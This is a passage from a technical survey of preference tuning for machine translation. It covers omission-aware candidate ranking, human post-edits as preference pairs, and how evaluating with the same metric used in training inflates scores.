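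The first version leaves out "only", which turns a restriction into a general request. KIWI-XXL still scored it 69.4, against 45.5 for the second, so a pair built from these scores would have the incomplete translation as the chosen one. The second version may have scored lower because "contribute" is an odd verb here, but that does less harm than leaving out "only".

### Ranking by word alignment alone

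A developer could avoid this error by ranking candidates by completeness instead of by the quality metric. Wu, Nagata and colleagues did this in *Word Alignment as Preference for Machine Translation* (2024), using a word aligner, a program that links source words to their counterparts in the translation. They scored each candidate by the share of source words with at least one link.

The candidate pool usually contained a human translation, one by ChatGPT and one by the translation service DeepL. Wu and colleagues paired the highest-scoring translation with the lowest-scoring one, dropped pairs less than five points apart, and trained ALMA-13B on about 20,000 pairs with DPO. They also had to filter out candidates that copied the source text, because a copied word aligns perfectly with itself.

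On the 100 Chinese–English sentences with ALMA's lowest COMET scores, three volunteers found no omission in 80% of the trained model's translations, compared with 56% of ALMA's. Part of this gain is probably an artefact, because picking the sentences on which ALMA scored worst favours any other model.

General quality did not improve with it. Over all test sentences, COMET rose from 84.4 to 84.6 for translation into English but fell from 86.8 to 86.0 for translation out of English, where every direction got worse. (The paper's overall averages, 76.83 before training and 76.59 after, are too low because they leave one direction out of the sum.) An aligner only checks that a word has a counterpart, so it can miss a sentence that doesn't make sense.

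The aligner is still useful alongside KIWI-XXL. On HalOmi, its scores had a correlation of 0.64 with the omission labels, better than KIWI-XXL's 0.54. The first version of M2PO therefore added the aligner's score to KIWI-XXL's. The revised version uses a language model instead, with a correlation of 0.71.

### Correcting the metric score

In the revised version, GPT-4o-mini compares each candidate with the source and assigns it one of four labels. Wang and colleagues then multiply the candidate's KIWI-XXL score by the factor for that label.

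| Label | Meaning | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Full match | same meaning, nothing missing | 1.0 |
| High partial match | core meaning kept, minor errors or omissions | 0.7 |
| Low partial match | core meaning lost or changed, some correct fragments | 0.3 |
| No match | unrelated or hallucinated | 0.1 |

The correction doesn't change the order in the recycling example. GPT-4o-mini labelled the version without "only" a high partial match, which reduces its score from 69.4 to 48.6, still above 45.5. The order does change in the two other published examples. In one, KIWI-XXL gave 80.1 to a Chinese translation with the English word "evacuated" left in it, and 73.9 to a clean translation. The low partial label reduces the first score to 24.0.

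M2PO then mixes in the model's confidence, which is the log-probability that the model under training assigns to each candidate. It first rescales both numbers so that the candidates for each sentence have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The mixed score is

$$r = (1-\alpha)\,\hat r_s + \alpha\,\hat r_\pi$$

where r̂_s is the rescaled corrected score and r̂_π the rescaled log-probability. The weight α rises steadily from 0.1 to 0.9 during training. The reasoning is that fixed scores become less informative as the model improves, while the model's own judgment gets better.

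The next table applies these steps to four translations of the Cologne sentence, with invented scores and probabilities.

| Candidate | Metric score | Factor | Corrected score | Log-probability | Mixed, α = 0.1 | Mixed, α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The train to Cologne is cancelled today. | 88 | 0.7 | 61.6 | −9 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| The train to Cologne is delayed today because of a strike. | 82 | 0.3 | 24.6 | −10 | −0.46 | 0.61 |
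| Because of a strike, the train to Cologne does not take place today. | 79 | 1.0 | 79.0 | −17 | 1.12 | 0.19 |
| Cologne is famous for its cathedral. | 40 | 0.1 | 4.0 | −35 | −1.33 | −1.62 |

M2PO pairs the best candidate with the worst and the second-best with the second-worst. With the raw metric scores, the translation with the omission would rank above the sentence about the cathedral in the first pair, and the translation with the false "delayed" would rank above the clumsy but complete one in the second. With the corrected scores, the complete translation ranks first and both pairs are in the right order.

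The schedule can undo this, because the translation that omits the strike is also the most probable and ranks first again once α passes about 0.43. The method relies on early training to make the complete translation more probable by then.

### Four pairs from eight candidates

With eight candidates per sentence, the same pairing rule gives four pairs. The loss adds up their contrastive terms, a listwise term and an SFT term:

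$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{4} w_i \log \sigma(m_i) + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rank}} - \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x), \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{g_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{g_j/\tau}}$$

Here m_i is the margin of pair i, g_i is the gap between the pair's two mixed scores, and y* is the top-ranked candidate. The margin is calculated without a reference model, as in CPO. Pairs with larger gaps get more weight, which should reduce the influence of near-ties.

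M2PO learns mainly from one pair per sentence because its weighting is steep. With τ at 0.3, as in the first version, and eight mixed scores evenly spaced with a standard deviation of 1, the best-worst pair gets 95% of the weight, the next pair 5% and the other two almost nothing. Disagreement between the metric and the model shrinks the gaps between scores and evens out the weights somewhat, but the best-worst pair still gets most of the weight.

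The listwise term uses the whole pool. It turns the corrected scores into a probability distribution P_s over the candidates, does the same with the model's log-probabilities to get P_π, and penalises the difference:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rank}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{8} P_s(y_k)\,\log P_\pi(y_k)$$

Because P_s leaves out the model's confidence, this term keeps pulling the model towards the external ranking even late in training.

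Wang and colleagues tested parts of the loss in the first version, using ALMA-7B and 16 candidates. Training on a single pair lowered XCOMET by 1.0 points for translation out of English and by 0.15 for translation into English. Removing the SFT term lowered it by more than five points in both directions, to below the score before training.

### Results on WMT23

For the revised experiments, the team trained GemmaX2 on about 20,000 source sentences with 160,000 candidates, covering English paired with Chinese, German and Japanese. The scores below are averages over the six directions on WMT's 2023 test data, and Gemini again judged coverage.

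| | Coverage | XCOMET | COMET-22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GemmaX2 before training | 96.09 | 87.16 | 83.36 |
| SFT on top-ranked candidates | 96.81 | 87.79 | 83.74 |
| SFT on human reference translations | 97.06 | 87.72 | – |
| CPO | 97.13 | 88.59 | 84.03 |
| M2PO | 97.87 | 89.67 | 84.61 |

M2PO leads on all three measures. COMET-22 is the most useful check because it compares each translation with a human one and was not used to rank the candidates. Japanese accounts for over 60% of M2PO's COMET-22 lead over CPO, and the lead is only 0.2 points for English–Chinese.

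The ablations make it harder to credit the faithfulness labels.

| Change to M2PO | Coverage | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.87 | 89.67 |
| Corrected score only (α = 0 throughout) | 96.98 | 89.44 |
| Model's confidence only (α = 1 throughout) | 96.67 | 88.32 |
| No listwise term | 97.15 | 89.19 |
| Milder factors (1.0, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1) | 97.53 | 89.55 |
| Factor of 0 for anything but a full match | 97.90 | 89.02 |

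When M2PO uses the corrected score alone, it still uses the labels, but its coverage is slightly below CPO's. The labels alone therefore can't explain M2PO's lead in coverage. Most of that lead appears only when the model's confidence gradually takes over from the score, which is surprising because confidence favours short translations.

The strictest factors gave about the same coverage as the standard ones but lowered the XCOMET score by 0.65 points. With a factor of zero, a translation with one small fault scores the same as an unrelated sentence, so the ranking loses information about translations whose quality falls between the two.

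The team compared these settings on the same test data as the main results, which probably makes M2PO look slightly better than it is. M2PO still scored higher than CPO on WMT's 2024 data for translation out of English, with coverage of 97.31 against 96.72 and a COMET-22 score of 84.92 against 84.51.

### Language models as judges

GPT-4o-mini generated some of the candidate translations (about 110,000 before filtering) and then labelled all 160,000 candidates, at a cost of about nine dollars. In all three published examples it labelled its own translation a full match, including the recycling notice, where it had left out "completely". If it generally scores its own translations too highly, M2PO also trains the model to imitate GPT-4o-mini.

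On HalOmi, GPT-4o-mini correctly labeled 78% of partial omissions but only 65% of translations without omissions. Some of the apparent false alarms may be justified, because a complete translation can still contain a hallucination or a wrong word, but others would push good candidates down the ranking.

Wang and colleagues used Gemini for the coverage score so that the model could not raise its score just by matching GPT-4o-mini's preferences. This is a sensible precaution, but the two judges may miss the same omissions. Both correlated less well with the translators' labels when the test included partial omissions. XCOMET is no better suited to finding the omissions they miss, because it shares KIWI-XXL's weakness.

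An earlier experiment used a single automatic hallucination detector for both purposes. Tang, Chatterjee and Garg (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization*, had the 7-billion-parameter ALMA-R translate millions of English news sentences and ran the detector on the results. It flagged fewer than 0.5% of them in each language. They paired flagged translations (rejected) with other attempts at the same sentences that passed the detector (chosen). Training with CPO on these pairs and the original ALMA-R data cut the share of flagged translations by 96% on average.

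Native speakers confirmed severe errors in 97% of the flagged Chinese translations and 87% of the German ones, so most of the hallucinations that Tang and colleagues removed were real. The check did not cover hallucinations that the detector missed, and those could have remained as common as before.

Only people who read the source can find the omissions that automatic judges miss. Wang and colleagues ran a human evaluation, but it left out the CPO and SFT models, so the evidence for M2PO's advantage over them comes only from automatic scores.

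## Human corrections as the chosen translation

Many companies already pay translators to check machine translations against the source and correct them, a job known as post-editing. Each correction yields a preference pair, with the corrected text, or post-edit, as the chosen translation and the machine's version as the rejected one, so no metric is needed to rank them.

Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024), in *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*, expect pairs of a machine translation and its human correction to be more reliable than votes between two finished translations, because the editor wrote the chosen version to improve on the other. Editors also tend to leave correct passages alone, so the two versions differ mainly where the editor saw a fault. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, found such close pairs much more useful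 for training a chat model, although their editor was GPT-4-turbo rather than a person. Training on its revisions of the model's answers raised the model's score on a benchmark of hard questions by up to 7.65 points. With the same loss function but new answers written by GPT-4-turbo instead of revisions, even the best version of the model scored 1.7 points below where it started.

### What editors catch and what they miss

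Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, had two groups correct French machine translations of research abstracts on language technology. One group consisted of translators, linguists and students, and the other of researchers in the field. Their corrections raised COMET scores by less than one point. Annotators also counted errors in 24 of the abstracts, weighted them by severity and converted the result to a 100-point scale, which is not directly comparable with COMET's. The machine translations scored 61.7, the first group's corrections 77.9 and the researchers' 87.2. Many of the errors the annotators counted were wrong technical terms, which fell from 4.5–8.1 per abstract to 2.6 or fewer after editing.

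Editors also leave some faults uncorrected. Of about 360 faulty passages per group, the translators corrected 54% and left 37% unchanged, while the researchers corrected 72% and left 19% unchanged. A missed fault appears in both versions in the preference pair, so the contrastive loss does little to discourage it, and an SFT term on the post-edit reinforces it.

CometKiwi's scores had little influence on the editors in Marmonier, Sagot and Bawden (2026), *Hindsight Quality Prediction Experiments in Multi-Candidate Human-Post-Edited Machine Translation*. The editors saw nine French translations of each of about 6,000 Wikipedia sentences, along with the scores. DeepSeek-R1's translations were closest to the final text, at about 12 edits per 100 words, compared with 26 for the next best system. CometKiwi had ranked DeepSeek-R1 fifth on average and last on 15.5% of the sentences. For those sentences,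 a rule that pairs the highest-scored translation with the lowest would have used DeepSeek-R1's version as the rejected one. The comparison with the final text favours whichever version the editors started from, so it exaggerates DeepSeek-R1's lead. Marmonier and colleagues suspect that the metric lacks the factual knowledge needed to judge encyclopedic terms.

### Keeping the machine's version

Developers often use post-edits as SFT targets and discard the machine translations. Berger and colleagues tested the effect of discarding them, using TowerBase-7B with 7,000 English–German and 9,290 English–Russian post-edits. SFT on the corrections also made the uncorrected translations more probable, because the two versions share most of their words. The table shows how often the model gave the post-edit a higher probability per token than the machine translation, and the MetricX error scores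 (lower is better).

| | Post-edit more probable, German | MetricX, German | Post-edit more probable, Russian | MetricX, Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 57.8% | 1.14 | 59.5% | 4.19 |
| SFT | 61.7% | 0.92 | 57.2% | 1.27 |
| SFT, then preference training | 69.3% | 0.80 | 68.4% | 1.11 |

SFT accounts for most of the improvement in Russian, where the untrained model often translated its instructions instead of the text. Preference training then separated the two versions and reduced the errors further. A second stage without an SFT term did almost as well, so the extra improvement did not come simply from more SFT.

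The preference loss was identity preference optimisation (IPO). Unlike DPO, IPO sets a fixed target of 1/(2β) for the difference in log-probability between the chosen and rejected translations, measured relative to the reference model, and penalises the squared distance from that target.

### Twenty-seven translations of "transfer"

The same group, from Heidelberg University and the software company SAP, then applied the idea to company terminology in *Learning to Translate Ambiguous Terminology by Preference Optimization on Post-Edits* (Berger, Eschbach-Dymanus and colleagues, 2025). They started from a dictionary that lists 27 German translations of "transfer". "Übertragung" suits a transfer of data, "Übergabe" a handover of goods, and "Weiterleitung" a forwarded phone call. They selected 123,518 examples from years of English–German post-edits in which the editor had replaced the machine's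 dictionary translation with another one from the dictionary.

Their preference loss resembles IPO but drops the reference model, because the aim is to change the model's choice of terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PO}} = \ell\left(\overline{\log \pi_\theta}(y_w \mid x) - \overline{\log \pi_\theta}(y_l \mid x),\; \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)$$

The bar stands for an average over tokens. The function ℓ is half the squared distance between its two inputs when they are less than 1 apart, and grows linearly beyond that. With a purely squared loss, pairs far from the target produced gradients large enough to overwhelm the SFT loss. The team calculated both the loss based on ℓ and the SFT loss over the whole sentence and over the term's tokens alone, and tried different combinations of the four resulting losses.

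Suppose the machine wrote "Übertragung" in a sentence about plant stock and the editor changed it to "Übergabe". The model gives "Übertragung" a probability of 0.6 and "Übergabe" 0.2. Each word is one token, and the rest of the 12-token sentence is equally probable in both versions. The log-probability difference on the term is log(0.2/0.6), or −1.1. At β = 0.25, the value used in the study, the target difference is 2, so "Übergabe" must become about 7.4 times as probable as "Übertragung". Averaged over all 12 tokens, the difference is only −0.09. To raise that average to 2 by changing this term alone, the model would have to make "Übergabe" about 26 billion times as probable as "Übertragung". The whole-sentence loss therefore keeps favoring "Übergabe" almost as strongly long after the model has learned the term.

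The table gives the share of terms for which the model used the editor's choice. The last six rows show results from further training of the SFT model.

| | Term accuracy | COMET | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 43.5% | 82.58 | 69.7 |
| GPT-4.1 with dictionary entries | 37.1% | 82.24 | 69.5 |
| TowerBase-7B before training | 36.1% | 78.72 | 63.9 |
| SFT on post-edits | 53.7% | 83.14 | 73.5 |
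| SFT on terms | 56.1% | 82.74 | 72.3 |
| SFT on sentences and terms | 55.8% | 83.01 | 73.2 |
| SFT and preference loss on sentences | 54.6% | 82.65 | 72.2 |
| SFT and preference loss on terms | 55.9% | 82.62 | 72.0 |
| SFT on sentences, preference loss on terms | 55.6% | 83.15 | 73.5 |
| All four losses | 56.3% | 83.03 | 73.0 |

Random choice among the dictionary translations would give 24.9%. Most of the improvement came from ordinary SFT on the post-edits. Using all four losses together added another 2.6 points, but SFT on sentences and terms added 2.1 without any rejected translations. Some of these further gains may come from the stopping rule, since the team stopped the first SFT run at its best COMET score and the later runs at their best term accuracy. Rejected translations mattered less here than in the 2024 study.

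General quality fell when training did not include SFT on whole sentences. It also fell with that SFT when the preference loss covered whole sentences without emphasizing terms. COMET, which the team had adapted to the company's own ratings, dropped significantly in these three versions.

With the dictionary entries in its prompt, GPT-4.1 used a listed translation 98.2% of the time, up from 86.9%, but matched the editor's choice less often. After SFT, TowerBase used a listed translation 94.4% of the time. The remaining difficulty is choosing among valid terms, and Berger and colleagues note that editors choose differently. Term accuracy therefore measures agreement with one editor, and another editor would accept some of the terms counted as wrong.

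### Corrections of an older system

Post-edits can also become less useful as translation models improve. Dhaipule and colleagues at Amazon wanted to use an archive of corrections to older translation systems to improve GPT-OSS 120B, a much stronger open-weight model from OpenAI. An old post-edit is usually better than the output it corrected, but it may be worse than what the new model writes, just as some FLORES reference translations may be worse than ALMA's. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues give the example of a model whose answers deserve 9 out of 10. If the chosen answers deserve 8 and the rejected ones 6, every label is correct, but making the chosen answers more probable makes the model worse.

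Dhaipule and colleagues call preference data stale if, for many sentences, the post-edit is better than the current model's translation on a few aspects of quality but worse on most. For example, an old correction might follow the company's style guide more closely but be clumsier overall.

Minimal editing contributes to this, because it preserves the old system's wording. *Post-editese* (2019), which predates today's language models, describes the same effect as a footprint of the machine translation system. In Amazon's English–Hindi data, 55% of the post-edits were closer in wording to the old system's output and 24% to GPT-OSS's. This doesn't establish that the post-edits are worse, and Dhaipule and colleagues report no quality ratings of the post-edits themselves.

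### The StalePO loss

StalePO uses three translations of each sentence: the old post-edit y_w, the old machine output y_l, and a base response y_b, which the new model generates before training. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sigma(r_w) - \sigma(r_w - r_l) + \lambda \max\left(0,\; \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_b \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_b \mid x)}\right)$$

where r_w and r_l are the values of the following reward for the post-edit and the old machine output:

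$$r(y) = \beta\left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \alpha \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right)$$

The reference model π_ref is the new model before training. The weight λ scales the last term in the loss, and α scales the sum in the reward.

The first two terms of the loss come from D'Oosterlinck and colleagues. The first pushes down the post-edit's reward, r_w, and the second pushes the machine output's reward, r_l, even lower. At the start both rewards are zero, the two terms' pushes on the post-edit cancel, and only the machine output loses probability. Once r_l has fallen to −1 while r_w is still 0, the loss pushes the post-edit down with a strength of 0.05 and the machine output with 0.20. The loss tends to lower the post-edit's reward but doesn't always do so. At r_w = −2 and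 r_l = −3, it pushes the post-edit back up.

In chat experiments by D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, this downward version worked best when weaker models had written about 80% of the chosen answers. It then improved the model by up to 2.7 points, compared with 1.1 for DPO. It made the model worse when the chosen answers were GPT-4-turbo's revisions.

The λ term, taken from *BAPO* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2024), is an anchor that penalizes a drop in the probability of the base response. DPO measures change only on the two texts in the pair, and Lee and colleagues observed that it also made the model's own original answers less probable. The anchor adds 3λ to the loss if the log-probability of the base response falls from −12 to −15, and nothing if it rises.

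The sum in the reward is the token-level part and comes from *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024). At each position, it compares the new model's probabilities for every possible next token with those before training. If one token in a translation becomes twice as probable and another half as probable, the log-ratio of the whole translation doesn't change, but the divergences at both positions are positive and add up. Pushing r_l down therefore also discourages large changes along the rejected translation. Zeng and colleagues found that the term increased divergence on the chosen side, so they blocked its gradient there. StalePO keeps that gradient, but its downward push on r_w tends to reverse the effect. Unlike the terminology loss, this sum does not single out the words the editor changed.

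### Results for Hindi and Turkish

For Hindi, the team used a language model to select about 24,000 post-edits that corrected punctuation or replaced formal wording with conversational wording. For Turkish, they used 10,000 unfiltered post-edits. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged 5,000 translations per language on seven separate checks. The table shows percentage-point changes in the Hindi pass rates. "All" means a translation passed every check.

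| | Style | Accuracy | Fluency | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on post-edits | +2.0 | +1.5 | +12.1 | +1.8 |
| DPO | +1.0 | −0.3 | +0.7 | −0.4 |
| DPO with token-level term | +1.4 | +0.5 | +1.8 | +0.5 |
| DPO with anchor | +1.2 | −0.4 | +0.9 | −0.2 |
| Downward terms only | +2.3 | −1.2 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| Downward terms with anchor | +15.4 | −6.4 | +16.9 | +7.4 |
| StalePO | +20.9 | −5.4 | +16.5 | +14.9 |
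| StalePO, judged by translators | +15.9 | −3.5 | +37.3 | +13.8 |

Professional translators confirmed the overall gain on 2,000 of the Hindi segments, which is stronger evidence than a metric score alone. But they compared StalePO only with the untrained model, so only Claude's judgments support its lead over the other methods. For Turkish, StalePO gained 4.6 points and DPO lost 0.2, but no humans checked these results. The absolute pass rates are secret under company policy, so the share of translations that still fail is unknown.

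Dhaipule and colleagues conclude that all three parts of the loss are necessary. The anchor clearly is, since the model stayed near its starting point without it. But the downward terms and the anchor produced half of the gain without the token-level term, and the team did not test the anchor and the token-level term without the downward terms. The published variation comes from generating repeatedly with one trained model, so it does not show how much results would vary between training runs.

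The SFT results only weakly support the claim that the old post-edits were bad targets. SFT improved fluency and accuracy and slightly raised the overall pass rate, although it lowered the terminology pass rate by 3.3 points. It failed mainly on style, the aspect for which the team had selected the data.

StalePO's largest gains partly reflect Amazon's house style, which requires everyday transliterations, such as the English "enter" written in Hindi script. A client who wanted formal Hindi would need the opposite training. The model also simplified too much in places, and the translators attributed most of the lost accuracy to minor passages left untranslated.

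### What a ranking adds

Human corrections can supply terms and style rules that a general metric does not capture, and they avoid training a model towards whatever that metric scores highly. But an editor judges only the output they corrected, whereas a metric can compare any two translations, including an old correction and the current model's version. StalePO does not make this comparison, so it applies the same loss even where the old correction is still the better translation.

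D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest scoring each pair with a reward model and choosing the loss based on the scores. For translation, this would mean using a quality metric again, with the biases that the corrections were supposed to avoid. The Hindi experiment had already used a language model for part of the selection.

A developer could also ask a language model to correct the current system's output, which would be much cheaper than hiring editors again. These corrections may be less useful for locating faults, because a change is weak evidence of an error when the editor rewrites nearly everything. In *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (2026), a human editor changed 52% of the segments in human draft translations, while language models changed 87 to 99%.

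## Evaluating a model with the metric that trained it

Most of the preference-tuned models described so far learned from pairs ranked by a metric, and their developers often reported gains on the same metric or a closely related one. The usual precaution is to also evaluate with a different metric, as Xu and colleagues did when they tested ALMA-R with BLEURT. *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) investigated how much this precaution helps.

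### Direct and indirect interference

In an ordinary evaluation, a metric M scores a system's translation h(x) of a source sentence x, usually with a reference translation r. Under metric interference, another metric M′ has already influenced the translation:

$$\hat q = M(x, h(x), r) \qquad \text{becomes} \qquad \hat q = M(x, h(x; M'), r)$$

Metric interference occurs when the metric used to evaluate a translation model, or one that makes similar errors, also helped train the model or choose its outputs. Interference is direct if the metric chooses among finished translations at test time, as in MBR decoding. It is indirect if the metric influences the model's weights, for example by filtering the training data or ranking the preference pairs used in DPO and CPO.

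Pombal and colleagues expect indirect interference to distort evaluation less. Their experiments covered data filtering and MBR decoding but no models trained with DPO or CPO, so what follows applies to preference tuning only by analogy.

For data filtering, they trained versions of Google's small Gemma model on 80,000 translated sentences from a pool of 10 million. One version used a random sample, and each of the others used the sentences that scored best on one QE metric. The table gives English–Chinese results on WMT's 2023 test data. XCOMET and MetricX scored the translations without a reference translation.

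| Training data chosen by | CometKiwi | XCOMET | MetricX (lower is better) | COMET-22 | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 67.79 | 69.47 | 3.93 | 76.78 | 24.36 |
| CometKiwi | 72.99 | 73.23 | 2.59 | 79.28 | 26.57 |
| XCOMET | 68.54 | 74.75 | 3.30 | 77.51 | 26.13 |
| MetricX | 72.08 | 73.81 | 2.44 | 78.74 | 24.04 |

Each of the three filtering metrics scores the model trained on its own selection highest. Filtering improved scores on nearly all the metrics, but the scores don't establish which filter is best. A developer who evaluated only with XCOMET would choose the XCOMET filter, although the resulting model scores barely above random sampling on CometKiwi.

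### Choosing translations by COMET

To study direct interference, the team had Tower-v2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter translation model, generate 20 candidates per sentence and picked one with MBR decoding. Greedy decoding was the baseline. The results are again for English–Chinese, where the effects were strongest.

| Decoding | COMET-22 | BLEURT | CometKiwi | MetricX (lower is better) | chrF | BLEU |
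|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 1.40 | 43.23 | 44.46 |
| MBR with COMET-22 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 1.30 | 39.75 | 40.21 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 1.29 | 38.91 | 39.14 |

Choosing translations by COMET raised the COMET score by more than a point and lowered chrF by three and a half points. Normally, when one system leads another by this much on COMET, people agree that it is better more than 90% of the time. Pombal and colleagues think that figure is too high when COMET also chose the translations.

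A minority of sentences caused the disagreement between the two metrics. When the team compared the 7-billion-parameter model with a 70-billion-parameter version, an improvement that did not involve COMET, COMET and chrF changed in the same direction for more than 70% of sentences. With MBR decoding, that share was still about 63%, but for about a third of sentences COMET rose while chrF fell. Even where chrF stayed the same, COMET rose by almost two points on average.

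A lower chrF score may only reflect different wording, so the team also looked at human scores from WMT's 2024 evaluation. They compared Tower-v2-70B, which had used MBR decoding with COMET, with four systems that had not used COMET, then did the same for GPT-4. Tower's COMET scores were inflated relative to the human scores, much as they had been relative to chrF. That year, this version of Tower came first in the automatic ranking for every language pair, but not in the human ranking.

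### Why a second neural metric is not independent

The candidate that a metric scores highest tends to be overrated, and a second metric would expose this only if its errors were unrelated to the first metric's. But COMET, BLEURT and MetricX have similar architectures and were trained in similar ways. If two metrics have equally large errors with a correlation of 0.5, a translation that one overrates by 2 points will, on average, score 1 point too high on the other.

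Pombal and colleagues found that when they chose translations by BLEURT, COMET scores were also too high relative to chrF, though by less than when they chose by COMET. BLEURT and COMET scores had a correlation of 0.75 on single translations. Some of that correlation reflects real quality, which both metrics measure, so it doesn't measure how many errors they share.

BLEURT scores fell slightly when COMET was used to choose the English–Chinese translations, which could have served as a warning. But in the other three language directions, all the neural metrics agreed. Lexical metrics do not share the neural metrics' training, but they are biased against new wordings.

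The problem remains when the judge is a prompted language model. On Chinese–English, choosing translations with Prometheus 2, an open model built for evaluation, raised the average Prometheus 2 score from 3.54 to 4.06, but COMET fell from 81.58 to 80.78 and chrF from 49.80 to 46.99.

In the filtering results, chrF mostly rose along with the neural metrics, which fits the expectation that indirect interference is weaker. The preference tuning results are less consistent. CPO on the ALMA-R pairs raised neural scores and lowered lexical ones for translation out of English, which resembles MBR decoding more than filtering. CPO on MT-Pref raised both. When the pairs come from a model's own ranked samples, training also teaches the model to produce what the metric would have selected, so some of the distortion from direct selection may carry over to the tuned model. Measuring how much would require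 human ratings of tuned models.

### Correcting the score

Pombal and colleagues' remedy, MintAdjust, replaces the score of the interfering metric with a prediction based on other metrics. It works in three steps:

1. Score translations from a system that did not use the interfering metric, here Tower-v2 with greedy decoding. The metrics are COMET, chrF, CometKiwi, XCOMET and MetricX.
2. Train a random forest, a standard prediction method that averages many decision trees, to predict the COMET score from the other four.
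3. Apply it to the affected system and use the prediction in place of the measured COMET score.

Suppose unaffected translations with a given set of scores on the other four metrics average 87 on COMET. If an MBR translation with the same four scores gets 89, its corrected score is about 87. The method needs no human ratings, but it removes only the part of the inflation that the other metrics don't share.

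The team tested it on 11 language pairs from WMT 2024 by checking how well each metric ranked Tower against other systems. Their measure, soft pairwise accuracy, compares the p-values from two significance tests of whether one system is better than another, one using human scores and the other using the metric. If the p-values are 0.02 for the human scores and 0.40 for the metric, that comparison counts as 1 − 0.38 = 0.62. The last column includes only comparisons with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

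| | All systems | Strong systems |
|---|---|---|
| COMET (the interfering metric) | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
| XCOMET | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| MetricX | 0.8219 | 0.6522 |
| Average of the other metrics' system scores | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| MintAdjust | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |

Replacing COMET with XCOMET or MetricX made the ranking slightly worse, even though COMET had selected Tower's translations. MintAdjust was the most accurate, but its lead over uncorrected COMET was negligible for all systems and only 0.007 for the strong ones, based on 32 comparisons. Its accuracy rose to 0.8656 when it used only reference-based metrics as inputs and trained on data from all the other systems. The team found that setting on the same test data, so it may not do as well on other data.

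The method would be easy to apply to preference tuning, because the developer always has the untuned model. For example, someone evaluating ALMA-R could fit the correction on ALMA's translations. Pombal and colleagues leave this case to future work and point out that too few human ratings exist to study it.

### Direct Quality Optimization

One preference-tuning experiment did include a detailed human check. In *Cross-lingual Human-Preference Alignment for Neural Machine Translation with Direct Quality Optimization*, Uhlig, Wuebker and colleagues (2024) used CometKiwi to rank a model's own translations. The NVIDIA model has 500 million parameters and translates from English into 30 languages, but they tuned it on only five: Chinese, German, Hindi, Russian and Spanish.

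In each round of Direct Quality Optimization (DQO), the team drew 8,000 English segments, assigned each to one of the five languages, and had the model produce 64 random samples and a greedy translation of each. The candidate with the highest CometKiwi score became the chosen translation. The team picked the rejected one at random from the candidates that scored at least 0.005 lower, so it was usually not the worst in the pool. They trained with standard DPO at β = 0.5 for eight passes over the pairs, then generated new candidates with the updated model. Five rounds produced just under 40,000 pairs.

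The table gives scores on FLORES+, a later version of FLORES-200, before and after tuning. The neural scores are multiplied by 100.

| Target languages | CometKiwi | COMET-22 | BLEURT | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 5 used in tuning | 82.72 → 84.01 | 84.17 → 85.59 | 72.31 → 73.81 | 34.50 → 35.34 |
| The other 25 | 84.10 → 85.29 | 88.05 → 89.35 | 76.91 → 78.72 | 34.13 → 35.30 |
| The 11 unrelated to those 5 | 83.64 → 84.93 | 87.87 → 89.34 | 75.49 → 77.51 | 31.17 → 32.46 |

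All three neural metrics rose in every language. BLEU also rose in every language except Hindi, where it fell by 0.4 points. In the MBR experiment, by contrast, lexical scores fell as the neural ones rose. The rise in both kinds of metric here suggests that the model didn't just learn to score well on CometKiwi.

Professional translators then marked errors in 100 segments each of Japanese and Lithuanian, two languages unrelated to the five in the tuning data. The weighted error score per segment fell from 6.26 to 5.22 for Japanese and from 6.40 to 5.03 for Lithuanian, and both changes were statistically significant. More than a third of the Lithuanian improvement comes from two segments. The scheme gives 25 points to output that is not a translation at all, and the number of such segments fell from three to one. The number of major errors also fell, by 19% in Japanese and 16% in Lithuanian.

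### What gains in untuned languages imply

The 25 other languages gained about as much as the five in the tuning data. Some general behaviour probably carried over, such as leaving nothing out or not copying English words.

Uhlig and colleagues argue that this can't be the whole explanation. Latvian adapts foreign names to its own spelling and grammar, so George Clooney becomes "Džordžs Klūnijs". Before tuning, the model did this inconsistently. Afterwards it nearly always did, turning "Carolyn Wilson" into "Karolīna Vilsona". The tuning data contained no Latvian, so the model must have learned these spellings before tuning. They propose that the original training data mixed careful and careless translations, that the model learned to imitate both, and that tuning made the features of careful translations more probable, including some that never appeared in the pairs.

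The model could still have learned to adapt names from the tuning data. Russian, Hindi and Chinese also transcribe foreign names, though into other scripts. The model may have learned from those languages to transcribe more often, and then used the Latvian spellings it already knew.

A second experiment supports the idea that tuning moved the model away from its original data. The team applied DQO to a larger English–German model and measured its perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns a text a lower probability. On a million segments of the model's training data, perplexity rose from 7.2 to 9.4, while CometKiwi and COMET scores improved. Much of that data came from the web, and web collections contain many mismatched sentence pairs. But higher perplexity doesn't by itself mean better translation, because a model that had learned to exploit the metric would also move away from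 its training data.

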